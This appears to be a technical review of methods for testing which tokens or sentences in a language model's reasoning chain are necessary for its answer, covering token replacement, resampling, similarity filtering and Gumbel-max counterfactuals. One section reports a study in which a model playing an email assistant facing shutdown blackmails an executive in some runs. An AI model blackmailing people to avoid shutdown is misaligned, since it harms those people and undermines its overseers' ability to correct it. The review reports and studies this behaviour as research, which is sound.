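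$$\mathcal L=-\frac{\sum_t c_t\log P(y_t\mid Q,y_{<t})}{\sum_t c_t},$$

with both sums running over all the tokens $y_t$ of all the solutions. Tokens with $c_t=0$ drop out.

Between 6.7 and 11.6 percent of tokens were critical, depending on the model. Numbers made up more than 80 percent of the critical tokens for Qwen2.5-7B and more than half for Llama-3.1-8B. This is plausible, because "7 × 13 =" has one correct continuation, while most words have synonyms. Qwen2.5-7B's confidence did not help identify critical tokens, which had an average probability of 0.905, compared with 0.904 for the other tokens.

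Ruan and colleagues compared their method with ordinary fine-tuning and with two other ways of choosing the same number of tokens. One chose the tokens where the model was least certain, as measured by entropy, and the other chose the tokens that received the most attention. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over eleven mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Untrained | All tokens | High entropy | High attention | Critical tokens |
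|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 43.3 | 49.3 | 50.1 | 51.5 | 55.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.3 | 52.8 | 55.4 | 55.4 | 59.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.0 | 61.1 | 60.7 | 61.1 | 63.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.8 | 38.7 | 37.8 | 36.7 | 39.2 |
| OLMo2-7B | 33.2 | 39.7 | 39.3 | 38.6 | 42.3 |

Training on critical tokens gave the best average for every model. It beat ordinary fine-tuning by 0.5 points (Llama) to 6.4 points (Qwen2.5-7B), the entropy baseline by 1.4 to 5.0 points, and the attention baseline by 2.4 to 3.8 points. The result for Llama is weak, since the method did worse than ordinary fine-tuning on six of the eleven benchmarks and its higher average comes mostly from two of the others.

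Under the third definition, a token is critical if either replacement fails. This marks more tokens, and Qwen2.5-7B averaged 57.2 percent with it, compared with 59.2 percent with the stricter rule. Testing only the second most probable token gave 58.7 percent, so most of the benefit came from a single replacement.

### What a training gain says about the labels

Labeling a token "critical" is a claim that if the model had written something else at that position in that text, it would have reached a wrong answer. The benchmarks measure how well a different model, produced by training, solves other problems. Training with the labels could improve scores even if some labels are wrong, or fail to improve them even if all are right.

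Individual labels may be unreliable. Each is based on one greedy run per replacement, so a replacement that leads to the correct answer in 60 percent of sampled rollouts may count as a failure. The second and third most probable tokens may also be very improbable when the model assigns most of the probability to the first, and the method sets no minimum probability.

The gain could also have other causes. Training on a tenth of the tokens leaves the model freer to vary its wording elsewhere, and Ruan and colleagues report that their models produce more diverse solutions. The number of tokens cannot explain the whole gain, because the entropy and attention baselines used the same number. But there was no baseline with randomly chosen tokens, and the critical tokens are mostly numbers, unlike the rest. When the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on every number in the solutions, critical or not,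 its accuracy was between that of ordinary fine-tuning and that of the full method, so a simple rule that needs no replacements gave part of the benefit for this model. For Llama, training only on numbers was much worse than ordinary fine-tuning.

Even a comparison with random tokens would not establish necessity. *Entropy-KL Divergence-based Token Masking* (2026) describes a method that excludes some tokens from ordinary training because learning from them might make the model too certain or change it too much. On AIME problems, Qwen3-4B scored 45.7 percent with this method and 35.0 percent when a random tenth of the tokens was excluded instead. The choice of tokens affected the score, but the method does not test whether any token is necessary for an answer.

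Khandoga and colleagues included better controls when they used their scores in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from whether its own answers are correct. They gave more weight to spans with a large direct effect and compared this with equal, random and inverted weights. Qwen3-1.7B's final accuracy was 84.3 percent with their weights, 83.4 percent with equal weights, 82.5 percent with random weights and 81.9 percent with inverted weights. Inverted weights were also the worst for the other two models, so the scores seem to contain useful information. The gains over equal weights were small, at 0.8 to 1.1 points, and only one of the three was statistically significant at the end of training.

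These scores measure a token's direct effect, while Ruan and colleagues' labels depend on its total effect. The two can disagree about the same token, yet both improved training, so we cannot tell from a training gain which one correctly identifies the causes of an answer. A more direct check would be to replace each token in a sample of labelled and unlabelled tokens, run a few hundred new rollouts, and see whether success falls more at the labelled positions.

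### How much plausible alternatives differ

In *From Candidate Tokens to Final Outcomes*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) made many of the measurements such a check would need. They took 500 solutions by Qwen3-1.7B to problems that it solved in two to six of eight attempts, so that the success rate could rise or fall. In each solution they chose one position, nearly always among the 5 percent where the model was least certain of the next token. They then tried every token with a probability of at least 1 percent at that position, about five on average, and sampled 128 rollouts from each.

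The best and worst candidates at a position differed by 7.3 percentage points on average in how often they led to the correct answer. At one position in ten, the gap was more than about 14 points. This gap is the largest effect a replacement could have under the third definition, since it compares the best candidate with the worst, regardless of which one the model originally wrote. It is still far smaller than the 80-point fall in the worked example.

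The true differences are probably smaller still. With 128 rollouts, a success rate near 50 percent has a standard error of 4.4 points. If five candidates were equally good, their best and worst measured rates would still differ by about 10 points on average, or by about 6 points if the true rate were 90 percent. An average gap of 7.3 points is therefore about what chance would produce. However, Yang and colleagues simulated 5,000 datasets in which all the candidates at a position were equally good, and none varied as much as the real one. This shows that some candidates differ, but not by how much.

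Another of their figures suggests that most candidates don't differ by much. For each pair of candidates with unequal measured rates, they calculated the probability that the one with the higher rate was really better. It was at least 90 percent for 26 percent of the pairs. If no candidates differed, about 20 percent of pairs would reach that level by chance.

Among pairs of candidates whose measured rates of correct answers differed by at least 8 points, ranking the candidates by the probability the model gave them was almost no better than guessing which was better. A token can be likely because it is a common way to continue a sentence, which has little to do with whether it leads to a correct answer. Noise in the measured rates would also weaken any relationship between those rates and the probabilities.

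Small differences can still add up over a long chain. Yang and colleagues trained a simple predictor to estimate a candidate token's value from the model's internal activity, and used it to choose up to 64 tokens per solution at uncertain positions. On 100 new problems, accuracy rose from 50.2 to 54.5 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval for the gain is wide, from 0.6 to 8.3 points.

These results are compatible with the much larger drops that Ko and colleagues found. Ko and colleagues searched every position in a solution for the sharpest drops, while Yang and colleagues took one uncertain position from each solution. A few tokens may matter a great deal even though a typical choice between plausible tokens makes little difference.

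### Necessary for the answer or for the route

Replacing a token can change how a model reaches an answer without changing the answer. In the chain about 91, suppose an experimenter replaces "Try 7" with "Try 13". The model will still find that 91 is 7 × 13 and answer "no". The token "7" was necessary for the model's original route but not for its answer. To measure necessity for the route, the experimenter can use the same procedure with a different outcome, such as the length of the chain or whether it contains a certain calculation.

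Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Opening*, found a clear separation between the two on easy problems. They studied the first token of the reasoning chain in three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Most chains began with "Okay", "Alright", "To" or "First", and those beginning with "Okay" or "Alright" were much longer. The difference remained when the researchers forced the model to start every problem with each of the four tokens in turn, so harder questions alone did not explain it.

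In the main experiment, they changed the first token of an existing chain, kept the next 49 to 199 tokens unchanged, and let the model continue freely. This measures a mixture of the two effects described earlier. The first token can no longer affect the answer by changing the kept tokens, but it can still do so by changing what the model writes after them. The table shows the results with 199 tokens kept.

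| Problems and change | Model | Tokens still to come | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, "Okay" or "Alright" to "First" | Qwen-1.5B | 1,461 → 525 | 88.6% → 86.9% |
| | Qwen-7B | 1,019 → 347 | 94.8% → 94.5% |
| | Llama-8B | 1,348 → 666 | 89.0% → 85.9% |
| MATH-500, "To" or "First" to "Okay" | Qwen-1.5B | 266 → 2,260 | 62.8% → 70.9% |
| | Qwen-7B | 240 → 1,104 | 71.3% → 79.9% |
| | Llama-8B | 278 → 1,992 | 53.4% → 66.8% |

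On the grade-school problems of GSM8K, replacing an opening token that leads to long reasoning with one that leads to short reasoning cut the remaining reasoning by at least half, while accuracy fell by at most 3.6 points in any version of the experiment. One problem was to work out how many goldfish a shop had sold. After "Okay", the model found the answer, 110, then expressed doubt and rechecked it. After "First", it gave the same answer in about a third of the tokens. "Okay" was therefore necessary for the rechecking but not for the answer.

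On the harder problems of MATH-500, by contrast, changing a short opening to a long one raised accuracy by 7 to 20 points, depending on the model and on how much text the researchers kept. The short route often led to a wrong answer, and the longer route gave the model a chance to correct it. So a token that affects only the route on an easy problem can affect the answer on a harder one. The reverse change, from a long opening to a short one, lowered accuracy on MATH-500 by at most 4.5 points. The two changes started from different chains, and a chain that has run for 200 tokens after "Okay" may already contain much of what the model needs to answer correctly.

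The first token continued to influence the chain's length even when the next 199 tokens were unchanged, so the model must still have been using that first token. Liu and colleagues traced this influence to a few later positions where the model's predictions depended strongly on the opening. When they prevented the model from attending to the first token at those positions, the difference in length between chains starting with "First" and those starting with "Okay" shrank by 51 to 96 percent on the two sets of mathematics problems.

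Replacing a token can change individual answers while leaving accuracy similar, because new mistakes and new correct answers can cancel out. To show that a token affects only how the model reaches its answer, an experimenter has to compare the distribution of answers to each question before and after the replacement.

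## How the choice of replacement changes the result

Whether replacing a token changes the answer depends on the replacement. Suppose a model working out whether 91 is prime writes "91 is divisible by 7" and then answers "no", which is the target. With the 7 in place, 98 percent of rollouts end in "no". The table gives invented results for replacing the 7 with each of five other words and letting the model write everything that follows.

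| Kind of replacement | Text up to the edit | Rollouts ending in "no" | Necessity of "7" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym | 91 is divisible by seven | 98% | 0 |
| Corrupted number | 91 is divisible by 9 | 93% | 0.05 |
| Random word | 91 is divisible by lamp | 85% | 0.13 |
| Next most probable token | 91 is divisible by 1 | 70% | 0.28 |
| Contradiction | 91 is divisible by nothing | 25% | 0.73 |

Writing "seven" tests only whether the spelling matters. Writing "9" makes the claim false, but a number divisible by 9 still isn't prime, so the model can use the false claim and reach the same answer. The model might well have written "1" itself, and the sentence could then continue with either "and itself" or "7, 13 and 91". Writing "nothing" tests whether a false claim can lead the model to the other answer, while "lamp" mostly tests how the model responds to nonsense. An experimenter would call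 the token irrelevant after trying only "seven", but decisive after trying only "nothing".

Experiments have given different results on how much the kind of edit matters. *Fragile Thoughts* (2026) compares five kinds of error in partly finished solutions. Arithmetic errors lowered accuracy the most, by 18 percent on average and by more than 50 percent for two small models. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, found that task difficulty mattered far more than the kind of edit. They took chains that had led Gemma-2-9B to a correct answer, corrupted one step in one of seven ways, cut off the rest and let the model continue. The corruptions included changed numbers, swapped operators, false analogies and contradicted premises. The model then gave a wrong answer in 4 percent of cases on GSM8K, 22 percent on MMLU and 41 percent on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning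 tasks. In their statistical model, task difficulty accounted for 98.8 percent of the explained variation and the kind of edit for 0.8 percent.

Despite that small share, at least one difference between the edits was large. On the multistep arithmetic problems in BIG-Bench Hard, changing a number led to a wrong answer 64.5 percent of the time, while the verbal edits did so less than 25 percent. All seven edits were meant to mislead the model, so the comparison leaves out synonyms and plausible alternatives, which would probably have differed most from the rest.

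### Unnatural input

A replacement is on-policy if the model could plausibly have written it at that point, and off-policy otherwise. In the table, "1" is on-policy and "lamp" is off-policy.

Off-policy edits can make a token look more or less important than it is. The answer may change because the edited text is strange, even if the original token contributed little. Or the model may ignore the strange text and give the same answer, which makes an important token look unnecessary.

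An unchanged answer is therefore hard to interpret. On GSM8K, Gemma still answered correctly after 96 percent of Jia and Mu's edits, either because it never used the corrupted step or because it repaired the error. Jia and Mu had a second language model classify whether Gemma had ignored or corrected the edit in each such case. Across the three benchmarks, the share classified as ignoring it ranged from 4 to 89 percent, depending on how they worded the second model's instructions.

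The problem of unnatural input is older than reasoning models. Researchers who studied text classifiers used to erase words and see whether the predicted label survived. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, turned this into a standard benchmark with seven datasets in which people had marked the passages that support each label. Let $m(x)_j$ be the probability that a classifier gives to its predicted label $j$ for the text $x$, and let $r$ be the passage offered as an explanation. The benchmark defines two scores:

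$$\text{comprehensiveness}=m(x)_j-m(x\setminus r)_j,\qquad \text{sufficiency}=m(x)_j-m(r)_j.$$

Comprehensiveness measures how far the probability of the model's answer falls when a passage is removed, so it resembles a necessity test. Sufficiency measures how far the probability falls when only the passage is kept, so a low score means that the passage is sufficient. Suppose a classifier gives a film review a 95 percent chance of being positive. If this falls to 40 percent without the word "wonderful", the word has a comprehensiveness of 0.55. If it falls to 90 percent when "wonderful" is the only word left, the word's sufficiency score is 0.05. But a one-word review, or one with words missing, is unlike the reviews the classifier was trained on.

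A common objection was that nobody could tell whether the lost information or the strangeness of the input had lowered the classifier's confidence. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, thought this objection too weak, because for one particular trained model the edit plainly caused the change. They object instead that people expect an explanation to show what the model learned from its data. The model did not learn how to treat such inputs in training, so its response depends partly on accidents such as its random initial weights. In their example, a classifier has learned the sentiment of single words. If an experimenter replaces the word with a mask symbol, every explanation depends on the classifier's output for that symbol, which never appeared in training.

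They also compared five ways of removing the same randomly chosen words: deleting them, replacing them with a mask symbol, setting their internal representations to zero, hiding them from the model's attention, and averaging the prediction over plausible replacement words. The words were the same each time, so any difference in accuracy came from the removal method. Masking and hiding did the least harm. Averaging over plausible words often lowered accuracy by over 10 percentage points more than the best method did. Tests on language models could have the same problem, because a plausible replacement can add meaning of its own, such as sentiment in a film review.

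Their remedy was to include edited texts in the training data so that such inputs would be familiar to the classifier. This changed the explanations considerably. On a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, a search could find a few words that preserved an ordinary classifier's full confidence, but when the classifier had been trained on edited texts, keeping only the best words found still lowered its confidence by 14 points. The remedy is of little use for explaining an existing language model, since further training would produce a different model.

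### How language models respond to text they did not write

Language models also process their own text differently from other text. *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) measured the entropy of next-token probabilities, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many tokens. In models trained to act as assistants, entropy was three to four times lower on the model's own text than on other text. When five models answered the same questions, each had its lowest entropy on its own answers.

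To see how a single token contributes, they kept the preceding text fixed and appended one token at a time, from the most probable to less likely ones. In one example, the tokens were "were", "lived" and "built". Let $H$ be the entropy before the token, $H'$ the entropy after it, and $S$ the token's surprise, which is the negative logarithm of its probability. The results roughly followed

$$\frac{H'-H}{H}\approx a\,\frac{S-H}{H}+\beta,$$

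where $a$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to the data. A more surprising token thus tends to leave the model less certain about what comes next. An unlikely word also changes the meaning of the text, which could produce the same pattern. But entropy also rose when the researchers left the text alone and strengthened the model's internal signal for surprise, so oddness seems to have an effect of its own. An improbable replacement could therefore scatter the rollouts over more answers and make the original token look necessary. The experiment used simple prompts and measured only the next token, so it does not show how large this effect is at the end of a long reasoning chain.

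Models seldom identify such edits explicitly. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) warned four open reasoning models that someone might have altered their reasoning. The models detected changes only slightly more often than chance. On two of three benchmarks, most results were no better than chance even when half of the chain was missing. When told that the chain contained an irrelevant inserted step, however, the models found it in 42.5 to 89.5 percent of cases, compared with a few percent for a deleted or paraphrased step.

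A model that does not report an edit may still respond to it. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) found that leading models often return to their own preferred answer after inserted text without identifying the text as foreign. Asking a model about an edit therefore cannot establish that the edit is harmless.

### Edited sentences against resampled ones

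*Thought Branches* compares the two kinds of replacement. In its main test, a model plays an email assistant that is about to be shut down and has learned that the executive responsible is having an affair. Some reasoning chains end in blackmail. A second scenario concerns whistleblowing. The researchers tried to discourage blackmail and whistleblowing by inserting a sentence that expressed doubt, raised an ethical concern, suggested an alternative or otherwise interrupted the plan.

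They wrote some of these sentences by hand, copied some from other models, and copied others from the same model's reasoning in a different run. For the fourth source, the on-policy version, they let the model continue many times from the chosen point and kept sentences with the intended meaning.

The three off-policy sources changed the rates of blackmail and whistleblowing very little, with most effects close to zero. Resampled sentences had much larger effects, and for some targets they eliminated the behaviour. The pattern was similar at randomly chosen positions.

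The study also examined the 128 characters on either side of each insertion to see whether the model changed its plan. In the remaining cases, the model acknowledged the inserted sentence but kept its plan. The table includes a further test on MATH problems.

| Source of sentence | Blackmail: no effect | Blackmail: new plan | Whistleblowing: no effect | Whistleblowing: new plan | MATH: no effect | MATH: new plan |
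|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 64.7% | 14.0% | 78.5% | 9.2% | 64.7% |
| Another model | 26.1% | 64.2% | 25.7% | 70.5% | 24.2% | 49.9% |
| Same model, another run | 27.6% | 62.0% | 17.8% | 77.8% | 22.5% | 48.6% |
| Resampled | 11.4% | 67.4% | 7.1% | 87.4% | 32.3% | 55.1% |

In the blackmail scenario, the model disregarded resampled sentences less than half as often as the other replacements, but it changed its plan only slightly more often after them. These local changes therefore cannot account for the much larger difference in final decisions. Resampling does not have this advantage on MATH, where the model disregarded resampled sentences most often and handwritten ones least often. The paper suggests that this is because a mathematical correction depends less on its context.

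Naturalness alone may not explain why resampled sentences work better than handwritten ones, because the two can also differ in content. One handwritten sentence reads "Actually, I'm not sure about this", while a resampled one, "However, that's speculative", responds to a particular idea just before it. Sentences from the same model's other runs had the model's style but little effect, so fitting the context seems to matter more than style. Insertions composed by an AI agent with access to the model's token probabilities also worked less well than resampled sentences. Resampling can produce an expression of doubt only where the model sometimes generates one, and the model's decision may be easier to change at those points.

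### What resampling leaves out

Resampling uses only replacements the model might have generated. This helps explain an ordinary run, because it compares that run with others that could have happened. But it leaves some reasonable questions unanswered.

Resampling is a weak test of whether a model uses information that it nearly always gets right. In the multiplication experiment by Zhu and colleagues, inserting a false carry changed the product as expected from arithmetic. Resampling would mostly have produced the correct carry again, giving little evidence about whether later digits depended on the carry.

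Jia and Mu point out that models increasingly continue from text they did not write, such as search results, the output of other programs and the reasoning of other models. An off-policy error is a realistic test of how a model that reads such material responds to errors from outside.

The boundary between the two kinds of replacement also depends on a probability cutoff, since a model gives almost every token some probability. Yang and colleagues set the cutoff at 1 percent, *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* sets it at 5 percent, and Critical Token Fine-tuning uses none. Reporting the probability of each replacement would let readers judge how natural it was.

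### Discarding replacements with the same meaning

Resampling a sentence often produces the same idea in other words. If "Convert it to decimal" becomes "Let me find the decimal value", an unchanged answer doesn't show that the plan to convert was unnecessary. Bogdan and colleagues discard such paraphrases with their cosine-similarity cutoff of 0.8, a step they call semantic filtering.

The score depends on where the experimenter sets the similarity threshold. Suppose that 80 percent of rollouts with the original sentence end in the target answer, and that 100 resampled sentences fall into three groups. Fifty have a similarity of 0.9 or more and also lead to the target answer 80 percent of the time. Thirty have a similarity between 0.7 and 0.9 and lead to it 60 percent of the time. The other 20 have a similarity below 0.7 and lead to it 20 percent of the time.

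| Replacements counted | Number left | Reaching the target | Fall from 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 62% | 18 points |
| Similarity below 0.9 | 50 | 44% | 36 points |
| Similarity below 0.7 | 20 | 20% | 60 points |

The same rollouts give a necessity of 0.18, 0.36 or 0.60, depending on the threshold for how much a replacement must differ from the original. A strict threshold ensures that the alternatives really differ, but it leaves fewer of them and selects the ones furthest from what the model wrote. A loose threshold lets in paraphrases, which weaken the measured effect.

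Bogdan and colleagues set their cutoff at the median, so their filter discards about half of all replacements, whether nearly all of them are paraphrases or hardly any are. *Thought Branches* also uses the median but measures similarity with a different program, so the same cutoff value may not represent the same degree of similarity in both studies.

Similarity scores can also be high for sentences with opposite meanings. "91 is divisible by 7" and "91 is not divisible by 7" share almost all their words, so a program that compares sentences may rate them as close. The filter would then discard a replacement that could reverse the answer. Checking a sample of kept and discarded sentences by hand would reveal such errors.

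Even a correct filter does not determine what the alternatives have in common. Bogdan and colleagues found that a sentence expressing doubt was usually replaced by another expression of doubt, whereas plans were replaced by many kinds of sentence. The importance of a doubting sentence therefore largely reflects the effect of expressing that doubt instead of another. To test whether any expression of doubt was needed, an experimenter would have to select replacements that express none.

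### The same word in different tokens

Replacing a single token may change nothing that a reader can see, even though a token seems a more exact unit than a sentence. Vocabularies usually contain one token for "February" at the start of a line and another for "February" with a space before it. They also allow several ways of splitting a word, so a model can write "unbelievable" as one token or as "un", "bel" and "ievable", and "HIV" as one token or as "H" and "IV".

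Ayoobi, Armstrong and Mukherjee (2026), in *Say Anything but This*, studied how often models switch between such versions. They put brackets around 5 percent of the content words in news articles and told open models from four families to replace only those words. In more than 11,000 trials, the models sometimes produced different tokens that spelled the same word. The researchers call these phantom edits and sort them into eight kinds, including changed spaces, split acronyms and separated plural endings. For Gemma3-4B, 72.2 percent of phantom edits replaced one token with another, mostly by adding or removing a leading space.

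They interpret this as a reasoning failure in which the model treats a new token as a new word. The brackets may be a simpler explanation for many cases. A word directly after a bracket has no space before it, so a model that copies the word and drops the bracket will often use a different token. When the researchers blocked the tokens involved, phantom edits fell to between 0 and 5 percent of outcomes, and most models also left fewer words unchanged. This shows that the models could often find a real replacement, but not why they had failed before.

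A replacement can mislead a necessity test by changing the tokens without changing the text. Suppose an experimenter replaces the token "unbelievable" with its closest competitor, "un", and the model then completes the same word. The answer stays the same, and the test counts this as evidence that the original token was unnecessary, although the text never changed. This problem especially affects rules that require every replacement to fail, like the one in Critical Token Fine-tuning, because one such replacement can be enough to classify an important token as unnecessary.

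Replacing one token while keeping the text after it can produce a misspelling. For example, a tokenizer may split the name "Jubilee" into "Jub" and "ilee". Replacing only "Jub" with "C" gives "Cilee", which is not a word, so if the answer changes, the misspelling may be the cause.

An experimenter can catch both problems by comparing the visible text before and after each edit. She can group candidates that spell the same word, add up their probabilities, and choose a replacement from a different group. When the later text is held fixed, she can replace whole words. Phantom edits are also useful as a control. Ayoobi and colleagues propose giving a model the same text in different tokens and checking whether its arithmetic or reasoning changes. If such an edit shifts the answer as much as changing a word does, the test has not measured the effect of the word's meaning.

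## Whether the same run would have ended differently

Suppose a model has answered "yes", and an experimenter suspects that one token in its reasoning was responsible. She replaces the token, samples a thousand rollouts and finds that "yes" is less common. This intervention shows how new runs from the edited prefix turn out. She still can't tell whether the original run would have answered "no" if that token had been different and all the random draws had stayed the same. That is a counterfactual question, and the probability of necessity (PN) is the share of "yes" runs that would have changed in this way.

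The difference matters when a single run has had consequences, for example when a model acting as an agent has deleted a file and the file's owner wants to know why. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models*, complain that research on language models often uses the word "counterfactual" loosely for the results of interventions, which are only new, unrelated samples.

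### The same reruns fit several answers

In the simplest case, the answer is the next token. If the model outputs "yes" with probability 0.6 after the original token and 0.4 after the replacement, then 60 of 100 runs give "yes" with the original token, and 40 of the same 100 would give "yes" with the replacement. At least 20 of the 60 must therefore change. All 60 would change if the 40 were all runs that gave "no" with the original token. PN, the fraction of the 60 that change, therefore lies between 1/3 and 1.

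The true value depends on how the program turns random draws into answers. Here are three programs it could be running, where $u$ is a random number between 0 and 1:

| How the program picks the answer | "Yes" runs that change, out of 60 | PN |
|---|---|---|
| One shared draw: "yes" if $u$ is below 0.6 with the original, below 0.4 with the replacement | 20 | 1/3 |
| An independent draw for each version | 36 | 0.6 |
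| One shared draw: "yes" if $u$ is below 0.6 with the original, above 0.6 with the replacement | 60 | 1 |

All three programs output "yes" 60 percent of the time with the original token and 40 percent of the time with the replacement. Even a million ordinary reruns could not distinguish them, because each rerun shows the answer for only one version of the token, not the answer that the same random draws would have produced with the other.

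This hardly matters for a nearly decisive token. If "yes" has a probability of 0.99 with the original token and 0.02 with the replacement, PN lies between 0.98 and 0.99 whatever the program does. It matters a great deal for ordinary tokens. Yang and colleagues found that success rates differed by about 7 percentage points on average between the best and worst plausible tokens at uncertain positions. If the rates were 0.50 and 0.43, for example, PN could be anything from 0.14 to 1.

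### Adding noise to the scores

A language model has one advantage over a patient in a drug trial, which is that its randomness comes from a program. The experimenter can choose that program and keep a record of its draws. Ravfogel and colleagues and Chatzi and colleagues independently proposed doing this with a method called the Gumbel-max trick. At each position it has three steps:

1. The model computes the log-probability of every token in the vocabulary.
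2. The program draws a separate random number $g_w$ for every token $w$. The numbers come from the Gumbel distribution, which the program can produce by taking $-\ln(-\ln u)$ of a uniform random number $u$.
3. The program adds the two and writes the token with the largest total:

$$\text{next token}=\arg\max_w\,\big[\ln P(w\mid\text{prefix})+g_w\big].$$

A token with a probability of 0.6 is chosen 60 percent of the time, so the model writes each text as often as it would with ordinary sampling. But the formula separates the model's log-probabilities from the random noise, so the experimenter can edit the text, which changes the log-probabilities, and keep the noise the same.

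In the example, $\ln 0.6$ is −0.51 and $\ln 0.4$ is −0.92. The table shows two runs with invented noise.

| Run | Noise for "yes", "no" | Totals with the original | Answer | Totals with the replacement | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30, 0.20 | −0.21, −0.72 | yes | −0.62, −0.31 | no |
| B | 1.50, 0.20 | 0.99, −0.72 | yes | 0.58, −0.31 | yes |

The original token was necessary for the "yes" in run A but not in run B, where the noise favoured "yes" so strongly that the model would have answered "yes" anyway. One third of all "yes" runs are like A, so the probability of necessity (PN) under Gumbel-max sampling is one third, the lowest possible value in this example.

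To reuse the noise, Chatzi and colleagues store the state of the random number generator at every position and regenerate the noise from it. This takes far less memory than storing a number for every token in the vocabulary. Restarting the generator from the same seed would not be enough, because a run that resumes mid-text would use the generator's first numbers at the wrong positions.

### Inferring the noise behind a finished text

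Usually nobody has stored the generator's state. The text still gives some information about the noise, since the token that appears at each position must have had the largest total there. Ravfogel and colleagues use this to draw noise that could have produced the text:

1. For the token that appears in the text, they draw a total from the distribution of the largest total. If the scores are log-probabilities, this is the standard Gumbel distribution.
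2. For every other token, they draw a total from the Gumbel distribution shifted by that token's log-probability, allowing only values below the winning total.
3. They subtract each token's log-probability from its total, which leaves the noise.

They then add this noise to the new log-probabilities and again pick the token with the largest total at each position. If the new text is longer than the old one, they draw fresh noise for the extra positions.

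Many sets of noise could have produced the same text, so repeating the procedure can give different results. For an observed "yes" in the example, about a third of the repetitions would end in "no". Inferred noise therefore gives the probability that this run would have changed, while stored noise shows whether it would have.

### What the experiments found

In a 2025 conference paper, Chatzi and colleagues tested the method on Llama 3 8B-Instruct and Ministral-8B-Instruct. In one example, Llama had written a sad story about a Captain Lyra searching for a magical island, and the researchers changed her name to Maeve in the first sentence. With fresh noise, the story diverged from the original within a few words. With the original noise, the next sentence was identical, but the story diverged soon afterwards and ended with the captain reunited with her lost love. The name seems irrelevant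 to the plot, but changing it altered the probabilities enough to change the ending.

In a larger test, the researchers generated answers to 2,000 questions, replaced a random token in the first half of each answer and another in the second half, and regenerated the rest. Reusing the noise kept the new text closer to the original than drawing fresh noise did, for both models and across a range of sampling settings. This shows that the method works as designed. But Gumbel-max favours the original tokens by construction, so the similarity is not evidence that this method describes what "would have happened" better than another. The researchers suggest using the method to measure how much each part of a text contributes to a conclusion, but they did not test this.

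They also had the models invent census records and then changed the sex of each fictional person. With Llama, most men's incomes stayed the same or fell when they became women, and most women's stayed the same or rose when they became men, although the median income of men and women in the original records was identical. Comparing the original records alone would not have revealed this. Rerunning the model with fresh noise after changing the sex is also an intervention and could have revealed the average effect, but reusing the noise gives a matched pair for each person.

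Ravfogel and colleagues changed the model instead of the text, editing GPT2-XL to place the Louvre in Rome. They took 75 sentences in which the unedited model had placed it in Paris, inferred the random noise used in sampling each one, and ran the edited model with the same noise. Only 54.6 percent of the new sentences put the museum in Rome, and other details often changed. In one sentence, the founder and date changed from Bernard le Gendre in 1308 to Pope Hadrian in 1108. They also had the unedited model continue the first five words of randomly chosen Wikipedia sentences. The edited model's versions of these texts differed from the originals by 10 to 15 percent. Other ways of changing GPT2-XL and LLaMA3-8b had larger effects. Between LLaMA3-8b and its instruction-tuned version, for example, an Egyptian weightlifter became a squash player.

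They interpret these differences as unwanted side effects of the edits. Some surely are, but changing a single token also alters the probabilities of every token after it, so the distance between two texts can exaggerate how much the edit changed the model.

### What stability rules out

The main argument for Gumbel-max is a property that Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, call counterfactual stability. Suppose a run wrote token $i$, and an edit changes the probabilities at that position from $p$ to $p'$. The run may switch to another token $j$ only if the edit favoured $j$ over $i$:

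$$\frac{p'_j}{p_j}>\frac{p'_i}{p_i}.$$

Ordinary sampling can violate this. Aboulalaâ's comparison of sampling to a dart thrown at a line of length 1 describes a common method, inverse transform sampling, in which each token occupies a piece of the line in a fixed order. Suppose the model is about to answer the base-16 problem, each possible answer is one token, and an edit makes the correct answer, 19, more likely:

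| Answer | Probability before | Piece of the line | Probability after | Piece of the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 0.2 | 0 to 0.2 | 0.4 | 0 to 0.4 |
| 20 | 0.4 | 0.2 to 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.4 to 0.7 |
| 24 | 0.4 | 0.6 to 1 | 0.3 | 0.7 to 1 |

A dart at 0.65 gives 24 before the edit and 20 after it, even though the edit reduced both probabilities by the same factor and so did not make 20 more likely relative to 24. Under Gumbel-max, a run that answered 24 can only keep that answer or change to 19. A quarter of such runs change under either method, but the new answer is always correct with Gumbel-max and never correct with the dart. Listing the tokens in a different order would change the dart's result again. Chatzi and colleagues tried both methods on Llama and found that reusing the noise kept the text closer to the original under Gumbel-max.

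Stability is a reasonable requirement, but it is an assumption. When there are only two possible answers, it amounts to monotonicity. In the example with "yes" and "no", it rules out any run in which the model would answer "no" with the original token and "yes" with the replacement. PN is 1/3 because these runs are ruled out, but the reruns provide no evidence that they don't exist.

Stability does not single out Gumbel-max either, because other noise models are also stable. Ravfogel and colleagues therefore add an argument from the psychologist Louis Thurstone's 1927 model of choice. In that model, every option has a fixed value plus independent noise from one common distribution, and the option with the largest total is chosen. If a language model's sampler has this form and there are more than two tokens, the noise must follow the Gumbel distribution to give the right probabilities. But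 Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that they adopt Thurstone's form mainly because of precedent.

Chatzi and colleagues note that the guarantee can also fail when the program excludes unlikely tokens from sampling, as many systems do. Stability applies to only one draw at a time, so over a long reasoning chain, an edit that usually helps can still lead a particular run to a wrong answer, even if every draw obeys the rule.

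### When the texts fall out of step

Both methods match the noise by position, so the tenth token of the new text gets the noise that belonged to the tenth token of the old one. This makes sense while the two texts line up token by token. Once one text has an extra word for the same content, the noise that helped to decide the old answer is applied to a different word. Chatzi and colleagues can allow for an edit that is longer or shorter than what it replaces, but not for later differences in length.

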